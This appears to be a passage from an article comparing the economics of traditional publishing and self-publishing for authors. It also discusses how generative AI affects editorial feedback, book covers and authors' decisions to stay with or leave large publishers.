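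| Advance | Ebook sales at which self-publishing pays the same | Ebook sales at which the advance earns out |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | About 2,100 | About 5,700 |
| $50,000 | About 7,900 | 28,600 |
| $250,000 | About 36,500 | 143,000 |
| $1 million | About 143,700 | 572,000 |

An agent's commission, usually 15 percent, would lower the figures in the middle column by up to that much. Once the advance has earned out, the publisher has to sell roughly four times as many ebooks as the author could alone for the author to earn the same amount.

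Comparing earnings at $9.99 favors self-publishing, because Amazon has long paid 70 percent only on ebooks priced between $2.99 and $9.99, and 35 percent above that. Large publishers often charge $14.99 for a new novel. At that price, the self-published author would get $5.25 and the publisher's author $2.62, so the self-published author would earn twice as much per copy instead of four times as much.

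Print matters more for a bestseller. If a publisher sells 50,000 hardcovers at $30, with a royalty of 15 percent of the cover price, and 50,000 ebooks at $9.99, the author earns $225,000 from the hardcovers and about $87,000 from the ebooks. On the same assumptions as before, the author would have to sell about 45,400 self-published ebooks to earn as much without a print edition. That would require keeping about nine in ten of the ebook buyers or persuading some hardcover readers to switch. This is a gamble, though not an absurd one for a novelist with a loyal following.

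An author can use a publisher for some formats and self-publish others. In 2012 Hugh Howey, who had self-published the science fiction novel *Wool*, sold Simon and Schuster the right to print it and kept the ebook rights. Few authors have had the bargaining power to get such a deal, but the anonymous bestselling authors who spoke to Wired might.

AI has little effect on these sums when the advance is large. If it cut the author's costs from $5,000 to $1,000, every break-even point would fall by about 570 copies. That is a 27 percent drop for an author who turned down a $10,000 advance, and a 0.4 percent drop for one who turned down $1 million. Amazon introduced the 70 percent royalty in 2010, so a bestselling author could have made much the same calculation long before ChatGPT. AI may still change the decision, because an author who thinks the publisher's staff have stopped reading the book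 will be less willing to give up three-quarters of the ebook income.

### Writers who have no publisher to leave

The savings matter most to writers who earn the least from publishers, including those no publisher has accepted. In *AI is giving writers the support publishing cannot*, a November 2026 comment piece in The Bookseller, Stan argues that AI can give aspiring novelists the kind of editorial feedback they have always found hard to get.

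There is a good case for this. Most rejected writers get a standard letter or no reply, and a professional critique of a whole novel can cost more than a beginner expects to earn from the book. An LLM can read the manuscript in minutes, point out that a subplot disappears in chapter twelve, and do it again after every draft. Even if its advice is worse than a good editor's, it may help writers who don't have one.

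Another part of the research by Abdulhai and colleagues supports using AI in this way. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an LLM. Those who didn't use it, or used it mostly for information or advice, wrote essays similar to those of people without access, and felt just as strongly that the essay was in their own voice. People who let the LLM write much of the text found their essays less creative and less like themselves.

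However, the heavy users were just as satisfied with the result. That is a particular danger for a novelist with no editor to point out that the voice has gone. A writer who accepts the LLM's sentences as well as its advice may also be unable to guarantee human authorship, which some publishers now require. And an LLM can't make an offer for the book, which is what aspiring novelists most want from an editor.

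### Has anyone left over AI?

No established author appears to have publicly left a large publisher because of AI, though The A.V. Club warns that fewer authors may be willing to work with publishers in the future.

It is early to expect authors to leave their publishers. The feature came out only in late October, and many bestselling authors can't easily leave because they are under contract for several books. An author who did leave might not say AI was the reason, to avoid a quarrel with a company that still sells their earlier novels.

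Meanwhile, some authors are moving towards large publishers. *Shy Girl* was at the top of Amazon's horror charts before an editor at Hachette's British arm bought it directly from Ballard, according to New Statesman (2026). One agent told the magazine about colleagues who searched Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's ebook subscription service, for promising writers. It is still fairly rare for authors to find a publisher this way, but it shows that some who already earn the higher royalty think a publisher can add something.

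The closest thing to a departure involves Ilona Andrews, the pen name of a married couple who write fantasy. Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026) reports that Macmillan's Tor imprint withdrew the cover of their novel *This Crown Will Not Rule Me* in November 2026 after confirming that the art contained generative AI. The couple's contract and the artist's contract had both banned generative AI. Two other artists had spotted the problem and commented on Instagram.

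Andrews ended one deal over AI with a company that makes vertical dramas, which are short series filmed for phone screens, but there is no report that they have left Tor. They now plan to ask for the project files behind every piece of art they commission, so they can see how the artist made it. A self-published author would need to ask for the same files, and would have to pay for a new cover if they showed that the artist had used AI.
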